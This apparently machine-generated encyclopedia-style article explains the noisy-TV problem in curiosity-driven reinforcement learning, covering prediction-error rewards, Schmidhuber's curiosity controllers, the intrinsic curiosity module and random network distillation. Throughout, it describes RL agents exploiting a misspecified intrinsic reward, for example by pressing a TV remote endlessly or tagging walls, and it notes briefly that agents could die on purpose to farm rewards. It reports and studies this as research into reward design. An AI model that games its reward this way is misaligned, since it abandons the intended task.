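# Noisy-TV attraction and self-generated novelty in curiosity-driven reinforcement learning

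## Rewards for surprise and the noisy-TV problem

Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning trains artificial agents partly or entirely on rewards they generate themselves. A program learning a video game might earn the game's points plus a bonus each time the next frame differs from the one it predicted. This bonus draws the agent toward places it has not visited, because its predictions are worst there. It also draws the agent toward anything that stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. The standard example is a television showing static, so researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In a closely related problem, agents can keep producing new observations through their own actions, for instance by changing the channel or marking a wall, and collect the bonus without exploring.

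### Reinforcement learning and sparse rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and reward. At each time step it receives an observation (an image of the maze it stands in, say) and chooses an action (turn left, walk forward). The environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of all later rewards, each discounted for its delay. If $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it and so on, the return is

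$$r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2\, r_3 + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight future rewards get. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later keeps about 37% of its value.

Reinforcement learning depends on the agent finding rewards. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) gives the example of a shopper looking for a favourite cheese in a huge supermarket. With no hint along the way of whether the cheese is near, the shopper cannot tell whether walking in circles is worse than any other plan. The standard video game example is Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, October 2018) reports that its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. On the hardest games of this kind, the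 learning algorithms of that time often failed to find a single positive reward, which left the training procedure with nothing to reinforce.

Writing a denser reward by hand for every task is laborious, so researchers let the agent produce one. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the usual form of the sum:

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

Here $r_t^{e}$ is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task, $r_t^{i}$ is the intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, and β sets the balance between them. Some experiments drop the extrinsic term to see how the agent behaves with curiosity alone.

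Many intrinsic rewards rely on a forward model, a neural network that takes the current observation and action and predicts the next observation, or a compressed description of it. The network trains on the agent's experience while the policy is changing. Its predictions are poor wherever the agent has seldom been, so the prediction error can serve as a bonus for going there. If the environment is predictable, the bonus shrinks as the network learns. In the supermarket, the shopper expects fish around the corner but finds vegetables, and this error gives the shopper a reason to look around more corners.

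### The maze and the television

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) describe the thought experiment in full in *Episodic Curiosity Through Reachability*. An agent is in a three-dimensional maze with a valuable goal somewhere in it. The agent also holds a television remote control, and every press shows a random image from a fixed set. The forward model cannot predict which image comes next, so each press produces a prediction error and a reward, while the corridors become predictable and stop producing rewards. Savinov and Lillicrap add that the presses keep producing rewards even if the agent has already seen every show on every channel, because the order remains unpredictable.

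With discounting, a small reward that repeats forever can outweigh a larger one that is far away. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the goal is a hundred steps away, and γ = 0.99. The goal is then worth about 0.37 to the agent now. A television that gives a reward of 0.01 per press, forever, is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. An agent that ignores the goal and presses the button is therefore maximizing its reward correctly, so the fault lies in how the reward is defined, not in the learning algorithm.

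Even an agent that leaves the television may learn a worse policy. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a persistent intrinsic reward can bias the trained policy away from the best solution of the task, and that the reward is not guaranteed to fade when transitions are noisy.

### Surprisal, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. An event with probability 1 has surprisal 0. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and 1/8 gives 3 bits. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses surprisal as the intrinsic reward: $r_t = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$, where $x_t$ is the observation or its features and $a_t$ is the action. The paper also includes a working simulation of the maze with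 the television.

Entropy is the average surprisal for an observer who knows the true probabilities. If the world follows probabilities $p$ and the model believes $q$, the average reward splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log q(x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is a property of the environment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero when they match. Learning reduces the divergence but does not change the entropy. As Burda and colleagues point out in the large-scale study, an agent with a perfect model therefore still receives an average reward equal to the entropy of each transition, and it will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) write in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that one would instead want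 a reward that converges to zero.

For example, an agent might open a door that always leads to the same room, or press a button that switches a television to one of eight equally likely channels. Suppose its model initially gives probability 1/8 to each of eight possible rooms and to each channel. The agent then earns 3 bits of reward the first time it opens the door and the first time it presses the button. After some practice, it earns nothing for opening the door but still earns 3 bits for pressing the button. A single prediction error at the first encounter therefore doesn't distinguish a learnable outcome from a random one, and much of the later work on fixing this problem consists of finding other information that does.

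Many systems predict a single image instead of assigning probabilities to possible images, and use the squared distance between the predicted and real images as the reward. This amounts to surprisal under a bell curve of fixed width, so it has the same problem. A network trained long enough on static learns to predict the average image, a flat grey, but each new frame of static still differs from grey, so the error never disappears. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) calls this remaining error the noise floor.

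The two parts are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the model gets, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not yet learned and can be removed with more data. Jarrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet on a hidden die. A player who knows the rules bets on six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but the player can explain it afterward by inferring that the die showed a number from one to five. Further bets would teach this player nothing about how the game works. Someone who did not know the rules would learn from more rounds, even though the die is just as random.

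The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clear-cut. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knows the full physical state of a coin can predict its toss, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. The same is true of static in a simulated maze, because a pseudo-random number generator produces it and an observer who knew the generator's internal state could predict every pixel. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the two-way view contradictory.

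*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric, yet survives any amount of the kind of data a system ordinarily meets and vanishes with a single observation obtained by other means. If a coin lies in a closed box, for example, a thousand photographs of the lid leave the odds of heads at one half, but lifting the lid once shows which side is up. This matters for exploration because an agent's policy determines what kind of data it gets. "Irreducible" therefore has to mean irreducible given the agent's sensors, available actions and model. Uncertainty about the television is irreducible in this sense, because no action in the maze reveals the next channel.

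### Four sources of prediction error

Randomness is only one reason for a wrong prediction. Burda and colleagues, in the distillation paper, list four:

1. Too little data. The network has seen few similar examples.
2. Randomness. The thing to predict is itself random.
3. A model that cannot fit the truth. Its input lacks necessary information, or the functions it can represent are too simple.
4. Imperfect training. A good predictor exists among those functions, and the optimization process fails to find it.

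Prediction error is a good guide to exploration only when it comes from a lack of data. Visiting a state then provides the missing data, and the bonus disappears once the agent has collected enough. When the error has another cause, more visits only add data that the agent didn't lack.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues warn that a poor learning algorithm, an impoverished model class or a partial view of the environment can each cause the same problem as true randomness, so a "noisy TV" need not be random. For example, a door that opens only when a switch in another room is on follows a strict rule, but it appears random to a forward model that sees only the current frame. Imperfect training is the least clear-cut of the four causes, because a better optimizer or more passes over the data already collected may well remove the error, whereas the error from static is permanent.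 Even so, error caused by imperfect training is a poor reason for the agent to revisit what it has already seen.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) applies a related decomposition from statistics to curiosity, in which the expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of noise, bias and variance. Noise is the scatter of outcomes around their true average. Bias comes from the gap between that average and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets, and variance is how much the prediction would shift from one training set to another. A curious agent should look for high variance, because that is where more data would help, but it observes only the total error.

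Bhaskara and Wang think an agent can reasonably treat errors caused by randomness and errors caused by a weak model the same way. A network of finite size will never reduce some errors, whatever their cause, and trying to reduce them wastes its capacity. That seems right for an agent whose network is fixed in size, though the agent will also ignore regularities that a larger network would have learned.

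### Three kinds of noise

Noise also differs in its cause, and a fix that handles one cause may fail on another. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish noise that is independent of the agent, such as random pixels laid over its view; noise that depends on the state, such as a visible object that moves randomly in one part of the world; and noise that depends on the action, such as random pixels that appear only when the agent asks for them.

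The agent BYOL-Explore explored a small grid maze with four movable blocks along the route and a marker behind each block. It had no task reward, only a reward for errors in predicting learned features of what it would see next. With no noise, it reached all four markers. When the blocks moved in random walks, it hardly got past the second. It did worse still when a layer of random pixels covered its view on about a quarter of the frames. In the last setting, the pixels appeared only when the agent chose to do nothing, and almost from the start it chose that action endlessly. The differences are large, though they come from three runs per setting in a toy world.

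The result for independent noise is a little surprising, because noise that the agent's actions don't affect adds the same expected bonus to every action. In principle, it should not change which action looks best. In this maze, the random layer was so large that it hid the differences the agent needed to learn from.

Noise tied to a place traps only agents that come across it, and they can escape by turning away, whereas action-triggered noise is available at every step. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) uses a maze in which the agent carries the television and can choose a "watch TV" action anywhere to bring up a fresh image of white noise. The otherwise sensible filter of ignoring whatever the agent cannot influence removes static on a distant screen, but it fails here because the agent does influence the channel. For the same reason, Hou and colleagues use a coarser division between "state noise",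 where the television is already on, and "action-triggered noise", where the agent turns it on with a button.

### Novelty that is not random

Self-generated novelty is the wider category: new or unpredictable observations that the agent's own behaviour brings about, random or not. Changing to a random channel belongs to it, and so does behaviour with no randomness in it whatever. Suppose the agent presses a button once per step in front of one of these screens:

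| Screen | Unpredictable to a model that has learned all it can? | Still shows new images after long use? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among eight pictures | Yes, 3 bits per press | No |
| Fresh static at every press | Yes | Yes |
| Endless series of different pictures, following a learnable rule | No | Yes |

A bonus for surprise keeps rewarding an agent for watching an unpredictable screen, even when the images are familiar, while a bonus for unfamiliar images requires only that the screen keep showing new ones. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a form of intrinsic reward that would not be vulnerable to a television flipping at random among a few preset images, but could hold an agent forever in front of one that stepped through an infinite set of new images. Removing randomness from the reward would not solve the second problem.

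Real cases don't always fit neatly into one row of the table. Savinov and Lillicrap describe an agent in a simulated maze that had a laser-like gadget it did not need. When rewarded for prediction error, the agent kept tagging the walls with the gadget instead of searching for the goal. The marks were predictable in theory, but predicting them was too hard for the forward model, so the errors and the reward continued.

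Genuine exploration also produces self-generated novelty. An agent that opens a door for the first time produces a new observation by its own action, just as an agent that fires at a wall does. We cannot tell from the novelty of the observation alone which agent has learned anything about the maze.

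## Rewarding prediction error, from the first curiosity controllers to the intrinsic curiosity module

The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the forward model's error. It grew out of work on training two neural networks together. In the design that Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, describes, one network, the controller, receives the agent's inputs and chooses its actions. The other, the model network, receives the controller's inputs and outputs and predicts the inputs that come next. A few of these inputs are pain or reward signals with fixed target values, such as zero for pain. Every time step runs through the same loop:

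1. The controller computes an action from its current inputs.
2. The agent carries out the action, and the environment changes.
3. The model network predicts the new inputs without access to them.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model network to predict better, and the controller to bring the pain and reward signals closer to their targets.

Adjusting the controller requires an estimate of how a different action would have changed the pain signal. Because the environment's rules are unknown, the algorithm uses the model network to calculate how the predicted pain depends on the controller's weights, then shifts the weights accordingly.

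The model and controller networks can learn one after the other or at the same time. Learning at the same time saves effort in a complex environment, because the model only has to cover situations the controller actually brings about. But a bad model can make the controller perform "the same silly actions all the time", so the model gets no data about the alternatives and stays bad. Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness to the controller's actions. He also announced an extension in which the model would have to "model its own ignorance", so that actions could be rewarded for increasing its knowledge of the world.

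### Curiosity and boredom

The extension appeared in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). A companion paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), summarizes how it worked. The controller receives reinforcement whenever the model's prediction and reality differ. An extra output unit in the model network learns to predict the size of the model's error, and the controller learns action sequences that activate this unit. The controller can therefore seek situations where the model is likely to be wrong.

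The model trains on the observations that the controller's actions produce. As its predictions improve, the reinforcement for those actions shrinks and the controller stops choosing them. Schmidhuber called this boredom, and expected the controller to turn to parts of the environment that were still unpredictable. A robot with such a controller might push a cup until its model could predict where the cup would slide, and then push something else.

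Schmidhuber (2019), in *Unsupervised Minimax*, later described the scheme as a game in which each network minimizes the quantity that the other maximizes. Jarrett and colleagues give a modern version of the formula, with surprisal as the error:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\log q_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy and $q_\theta$ is the model with weights θ. In a fully predictable world, a good enough model can reduce the sum to zero, which leaves the agent with no curiosity reward.

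Schmidhuber saw that rewarding prediction error breaks down in a random world. In the companion paper he wrote that the controller will focus on "parts of the environmental dynamics which are inherently unpredictable". The model keeps making errors there, so the controller keeps receiving reinforcement even though nobody can expect the model to improve. He also objected that a reward for errors includes no estimate of how hard something will be to learn, although a sensible learner might begin with the easy parts of a world before those that need a complicated model.

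The noisy-TV problem is therefore about as old as the curiosity reward itself. The 1990 announcement described rewarding gains in knowledge, but the working system rewarded errors, which don't show whether the model will improve. The companion paper switches to rewarding improvement for this reason.

### Why the reward does not fade

Better learning cannot solve the problem, because the average surprisal is the entropy of the transition plus the divergence between the model and the truth, and learning reduces only the divergence. To derive this split, take the average surprisal of the model's probabilities $q(x)$ under the true probabilities $p(x)$, and multiply and divide by $p(x)$ inside the logarithm:

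$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{q(x)} \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)} \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy, and the second is the divergence, which is never negative. To see why, flip its sign and use the fact that an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \log\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \log 1 = 0$$

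The expected reward therefore cannot fall below the entropy, however well the model learns.

A television with 64 equally likely channels and a button that picks one at random has an entropy of log₂ 64 = 6 bits per press. If the agent's model initially gives one channel a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the other 63, the average reward starts at about 6.88 bits per press. Learning the correct probabilities lowers it to 6 bits, but no further.

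At a discount factor of 0.99, a television that gives 6 bits of reward at every step forever has a discounted return of 6/(1 − 0.99) = 600 bits. If the environment also contains 20 new places that each give 10 bits on the first visit and nothing afterwards, those places together return at most 200 bits, even without discounting. An agent that must choose between the two should therefore choose the television.

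If an agent can explore first and watch television later, the better plan depends on the distance between new places. Suppose the agent carries the remote control and can either move or press the button at each step. If the new places are one step apart, visiting them is worth about 182 bits after discounting, and the television afterwards adds about 491. The total of 673 is more than the 600 bits the agent would get by never moving, so exploring first is better. If the places are five steps apart, the tour is worth about 124 bits and the television afterwards about 220, which together are far less than 600. Even a single new place two steps away isn't worth visiting, because the agent would gain 10 bits but give up two button presses worth 12 bits in total.

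The agent keeps exploring only while exploration yields more reward than the television, which here gives 6 bits per step. It may well explore early on, when there are large errors nearby. But the rewards from predictable places shrink as the model learns, while the television's reward does not, so eventually nothing else yields more.

In 2026, Bhaskara and Wang tested an agent rewarded with plain prediction error on a 30-by-30 grid. The left half was predictable, the right half was pure noise, and the agent started on the boundary. It moved into the noise within the first few thousand steps and spent none of its late training in the predictable half. An agent whose reward had the true noise level subtracted spent about 95% of its late steps in that half. Bhaskara and Wang used a toy grid so that any difference between agents would come from the reward.

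The calculation changes slightly for systems that predict a single vector and use the squared error as the reward. If $y$ is the next observation, $\mu$ its true average and $f$ the prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\|y-\mu\|^2 \;+\; \|\mu-f\|^2$$

Learning removes the second term and leaves the variance. The reward that remains from watching a television therefore depends on how much its pictures differ, not on how many channels it has. Two equally likely pictures 10 units apart leave a permanent squared error of 25, since each is 5 units from their average. Sixty-four pictures that all lie within 1 unit of their average leave a squared error of at most 1. Changing how the system represents pictures can therefore change the reward a great deal, and the best-known fix of the 2010s took this approach.

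### The intrinsic curiosity module

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, wanted a curiosity reward for agents that learn from images. They give the example of an agent watching tree leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be in the next frame, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels will stay curious about the leaves forever, even though the leaves don't affect it. The researchers mention learning progress as a possible solution but knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. They therefore kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the model had to predict.

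"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" sorts the causes of change in an image into three kinds: things the agent controls; things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver; and things that neither respond to the agent nor affect it, such as moving leaves. A good description of the image would cover the first two kinds and leave out the third.

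No one writes this description by hand. The intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, learns it with three networks:

- An encoder turns the observation $x_t$ into a list of numbers, the features $\phi(x_t)$. In the paper's experiments there are 288 of them.
- An inverse model takes the features of two successive observations and predicts which action came between them: $\hat a_t = g(\phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+1}))$.
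- A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features: $\hat\phi(x_{t+1}) = f(\phi(x_t), a_t)$.

The intrinsic reward is the forward model's squared error, scaled by a positive constant η:

$$r_t^{i} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(x_{t+1})-\phi(x_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

The inverse model has its own loss, $L_I$, which for a choice among a few actions is the surprisal of the action the agent really took. The forward loss $L_F$ is half the squared error. Training combines both with the policy's objective:

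$$\min\;\Big[-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + (1-w)\,L_I + w\,L_F\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the sum of intrinsic and extrinsic reward, and Pathak and colleagues set $w = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The minus sign is there because the policy maximizes its reward. As in Schmidhuber's game, the forward model learns to reduce an error that the policy learns to increase.

The inverse loss also prevents a degenerate solution in which the encoder gives every image the same features. The forward model could predict those features trivially, so the agent would receive no curiosity reward. But identical features carry no information about the action, so the inverse loss would be high.

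The inverse model is also the reason the features can leave out the leaves. Suppose an image consists of a part $c$ that the agent's actions change and a part $n$ that is pure noise, independent of $c$ and of everything the agent does. Then

$$P(a_t \mid c_t, n_t, c_{t+1}, n_{t+1}) = P(a_t \mid c_t, c_{t+1})$$

The noise $n$ doesn't help infer the action, so the encoder can drop it without increasing the inverse loss. The forward model then no longer has to predict the noise.

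This argument shows that the features don't need the noise, but not that training removes it. An encoder with random initial weights passes on some of everything in the image. The forward loss probably helps remove the noise, since noisy features are hard to predict, but experiments are needed to tell whether the noise disappears. The equation also assumes that the policy does not react to the noise. If the agent tends to turn left when the static is bright, the brightness helps predict the action.

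The filter may also remove too much. Burda and colleagues warn in their large-scale study that such features may omit important things the agent cannot immediately affect. For example, the features should include the vehicle with another driver by Pathak and colleagues' own standard, but the vehicle's position helps the inverse model only when it changes the effects of the agent's actions.

### The test with static

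Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a research platform built on the video game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in one of nine rooms connected by corridors. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the vest and nothing otherwise, and each episode lasted at most 2,100 steps. In the version with sparse rewards, the agent always started in a room 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route.

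With a clean image, the standard algorithm A3C failed when trained on the task reward alone. Adding a curiosity bonus solved the task, and a bonus for errors in predicting pixels worked about as fast as the full module. The researchers then replaced a fixed 40% of the image with white noise. The pixel-predicting agent did much worse, while the agent with the module still found the vest. The paper's text reports a perfect score for the module, though a figure caption says only that it succeeded most of the time. The learning curves come from three runs per method, so a single failed run would be enough to explain the difference.

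Since both curious agents had solved the task without noise, the static is the likely cause of the pixel predictor's trouble. It probably added a large error at every step, which obscured the smaller differences in error between familiar and unfamiliar rooms. The static can't have attracted the agent, because it covered the same part of the view wherever the agent went, so the agent could neither approach it nor get away from it. The experiment shows that the module can find a useful signal despite noise. It doesn't test whether the module would keep an agent from settling in front of a television in one room, although by the same argument it should if the agent couldn't influence the television.

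The team also tested whether any fluctuating bonus would keep the agent moving until it found the vest by chance. They replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers drawn from several distributions, and none of those agents reached the vest. When agents started farther away, 350 steps from the vest, and saw a clean image, those with the curiosity module reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, while the pixel predictor and plain A3C never succeeded.

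The same paper also describes the opposite failure, in which the curiosity reward runs out. An agent trained only on curiosity in the first level of Super Mario Bros. covered an average distance of 319 in the third level without further training. After more curiosity-only training on the third level, the average fell to 97.5. The agent could not get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. A curiosity bonus should fade as the agent learns, but this leaves the agent without guidance when it cannot reach anything new.

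### Noise that the agent switches on

Suppose the agent stands in front of the 64-channel television and, at each step, either presses the button or does nothing, with equal probability. Nothing else in the view changes. How much would features that describe the screen help the inverse model predict the action?

If the television changes channels at random on its own at every step, the screen changes in the same way whether or not the agent pressed the button. The inverse model has to guess between two equally likely actions, so its loss is 1 bit with or without the screen. The gain from encoding the television is therefore zero, and the encoder can safely leave it out.

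If the screen changes only when the agent presses the button, the screen is the best evidence of whether it pressed. A new picture means that it did, and an unchanged picture almost certainly means that it did not, because only one press in 64 lands on the same channel again. With features that describe the screen, the inverse model's average loss falls from 1 bit to about 0.06 bits. Training therefore pushes the encoder to represent the television. The forward model then has to predict the next picture, which it can't do, so the agent keeps receiving reward.

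The inverse model only needs to detect that the picture changed. If the encoder processes one image at a time, though, its features must still distinguish between the channels, because the inverse model can detect a change only by comparing the features of two images. Pathak and colleagues gave their encoder a stack of the four most recent frames, so in principle it could record that a change had happened without encoding the pictures. The forward model could predict that feature almost perfectly, because 63 presses in 64 change the picture. But nothing in the inverse loss favours this solution over the obvious one of encoding the pictures.

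Jarrett and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that features from an inverse model can screen out purely random noise but may fail when the noise depends on the action. When Burda and colleagues put a television with a channel button in a maze, an agent with these features was among those whose learning slowed drastically. The features filter out what the agent cannot influence, but avoiding the noisy-TV problem requires filtering out what it cannot learn to predict. Leaves moving in the wind are removed because the agent has no influence on them. A channel that changes at random when the agent presses the button can pass through the filter, because the agent's action affects it.

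### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues in 2018 tested how much agents could learn with prediction error as their only reward. It used 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with two curious players, two simulated robotics tasks and two three-dimensional mazes, one of which had the television. The researchers recorded the game score only to measure what the agents had learned, and never gave it to the agents.

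They also withheld the signal that an episode had ended. This signal can reveal a lot about the task, because in some Atari games an agent can score well by collecting one point for every moment it stays alive. Without the signal, dying was just another transition, back to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because the model could already predict the start well.

All the agents received the squared error of a forward model as their reward. What varied was the description of the image that the model had to predict:

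- **Pixels.** The model predicts the image itself.
- **Random features.** An encoder with random weights processes the image, and its weights never change.
- **Autoencoder features.** A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short code from which a second network can approximately rebuild it.
- **Inverse-dynamics features.** The encoder learns by predicting the agent's actions, as in the intrinsic curiosity module.

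Burda and colleagues wanted features to be stable, so that the reward does not shift merely because the encoder is learning; compact, so that they are easy to predict; and sufficient, so that they keep all the important information. No option clearly has all three properties:

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
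| Autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse-dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe |

In a comparison on eight Atari games and Mario, agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every game, probably because a good model of pixels is hard to learn and small, irrelevant details can dominate the error. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and were somewhat unstable, so the researchers tested only the other two on the full set of Atari games. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored an agent pressing buttons at random in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. An appendix gives slightly lower figures, 71% and 67%, for most of the training period. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the games.

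Beating random button-pressing is a modest result, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could score even lower than random play. Still, it is striking that the score rose in so many games when it played no part in training. The paper attributes this to game designers' tendency to place new sights where good play leads. In Breakout, a player earns points by knocking out bricks with a ball. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, and losing all lives brings back the full wall that the agent has seen many times. Curiosity and the score therefore favour the same behaviour in Breakout, but this depends on the game's design.

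The near tie between random and inverse-dynamics features also suggests that distractions the agent cannot influence were not a serious obstacle in the Atari games. Random features have no way to filter these out, so if they had been a serious obstacle, inverse-dynamics features, which learn to ignore them, should have won by much more than 55 to 45. Inverse-dynamics features may still help in other ways. After training on one Mario level, agents using them transferred their skills to two others, whereas agents with random features failed to transfer when the colours changed from day to night. "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" treats this as only a hint, since it comes from just two pairs of levels.

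More computation also helped. With 2,048 copies of Mario running in parallel instead of 128, the curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In the maze without a television, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Results were less clear on five Atari games with sparse rewards. The reported scores were higher with a curiosity bonus in four of the games, but the differences were not large, and the balance between the two rewards was not tuned.

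None of these successes shows that prediction error is safe around randomness. Burda and colleagues did not observe the noisy-TV effect in the games, and they added the television to the maze to produce it.

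## Random network distillation and rewards for unfamiliar observations

A forward model fails in front of a television because the next picture is unpredictable. A reward for unfamiliarity instead depends on how well the agent knows the picture now on the screen, whether or not it was predictable.

### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

The simplest reward of this kind gives the agent $1/n(s)$ or $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ for being in state $s$, where $n(s)$ is the number of times it has been there. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* that the square-root version comes close to the best balance between exploring and collecting known rewards in environments with few enough states to list, even highly random ones.

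A count-based bonus shrinks as observations repeat, even if they appear in random order. Suppose a button switches a television among eight channels at random. After 800 presses, the agent has seen each channel about a hundred times, so a press now earns a bonus of about 0.1, although the next channel is still just as unpredictable. Mavor-Parker and colleagues mention earlier experiments in small grid worlds where agents with count bonuses reliably avoided noisy televisions.

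With camera images, though, two frames almost never match pixel for pixel, and nearly every count stays at one. Pseudo-counts get around this with a density model, which gives each observation a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an observation before the model trains on it once more, and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. If the model were really counting, and had met this observation $N$ times among $n$, the two probabilities would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving for $N$ gives

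$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Seeing a familiar frame once more barely changes the probability a model assigns to it, so its pseudo-count is high. A frame the agent has never seen can also have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles earlier ones. In 2016, an agent trained with a pseudo-count bonus explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, with a best score of 6,600. But Burda and colleagues considered such methods hard to run on many copies of a game in parallel, and in 2018 they proposed a simpler method, random network distillation.

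### The target and the predictor

Random network distillation, or RND, uses two neural networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network $\hat f$ trains on the agent's observations to produce the same list. The intrinsic reward is the squared error:

$$r_t^{i} = \big\|\hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

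The target network's outputs are arbitrary and serve only to give the predictor something to learn about each observation. The predictor matches them best on the observations it has trained on most, so its error, which is the reward, is high for a new room and falls as the agent returns.

Because the target network cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs, without normalization its outputs may hardly vary between images and carry little information. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean from each pixel, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They get the first estimates of the mean and standard deviation by running a random agent before training starts. They also divide the intrinsic reward by a running standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, because the size of the errors differs greatly between games and changes during training.

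The agent also keeps two value estimates, which are predictions of future return. One covers the game's points and the other covers curiosity:

$$V = V_E + V_I$$

This split works because a return is a sum of rewards, and it lets the two streams follow different rules. In the main experiments, the discount factor is 0.999 for points and 0.99 for curiosity rewards. At "game over", future points stop counting but future curiosity rewards do not. Burda and colleagues explain why with the example of Alice, a player who tries a risky jump toward a suspected secret room. If curiosity rewards ended with the game, a failed jump would take away everything she might still discover, and she would be too cautious. In fact, she loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar part. Future points still have to stop counting at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die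 on purpose and repeat.

When both reward streams ended at "game over", agents with two value estimates did slightly worse than agents with one. But agents found more rooms when the curiosity reward continued into the next game. Without access to the game's points, agents regularly found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one found 21.

The predictor's learning speed also matters, because if it learns too quickly, the bonus disappears before the policy has followed it. With 128 copies of the game running, the predictor therefore trained on only a quarter of the experience. OpenAI, where much of the work took place, wrote in its 2018 announcement that small details like this made the difference between an agent that never left the first room and one that could pass the first level.

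### Two sources of error fewer

Random network distillation removes two of the four sources of prediction error, namely randomness and a model that cannot fit the truth. The other two, too little data and imperfect training, remain.

For a forward model, the same input can have several correct outputs. RND's predictor receives the next observation, after the environment has made its random choice. The target network always gives the same output for the same observation, so there is no noise in what the predictor has to learn. If the predictor has the same architecture as the target, it is also capable of matching the target exactly, because it could have the same weights.

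The predictor can still make errors because it has seen too little data, and the method is designed to detect these errors. The method also depends on training being imperfect. If gradient descent found the target network's weights, the error would vanish everywhere, including in rooms the agent had never entered. Burda and colleagues raised this objection and answered it with a small experiment on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new examples of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples grew, so the predictor had not copied the target after seeing only the zeros.

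The argument about randomness applies to any fixed function of the observation. In an appendix, the researchers rewarded an agent for an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the observation. This agent did worse than the RND agent but better than one with no bonus.

### The comparison on Atari

To test the argument, Burda and colleagues built a second agent that used a forward model as its predictor. This model had to predict the target's output for the next observation from the current observation and the action. Everything else stayed the same, including the two value estimates and the normalisation. A third agent had no bonus.

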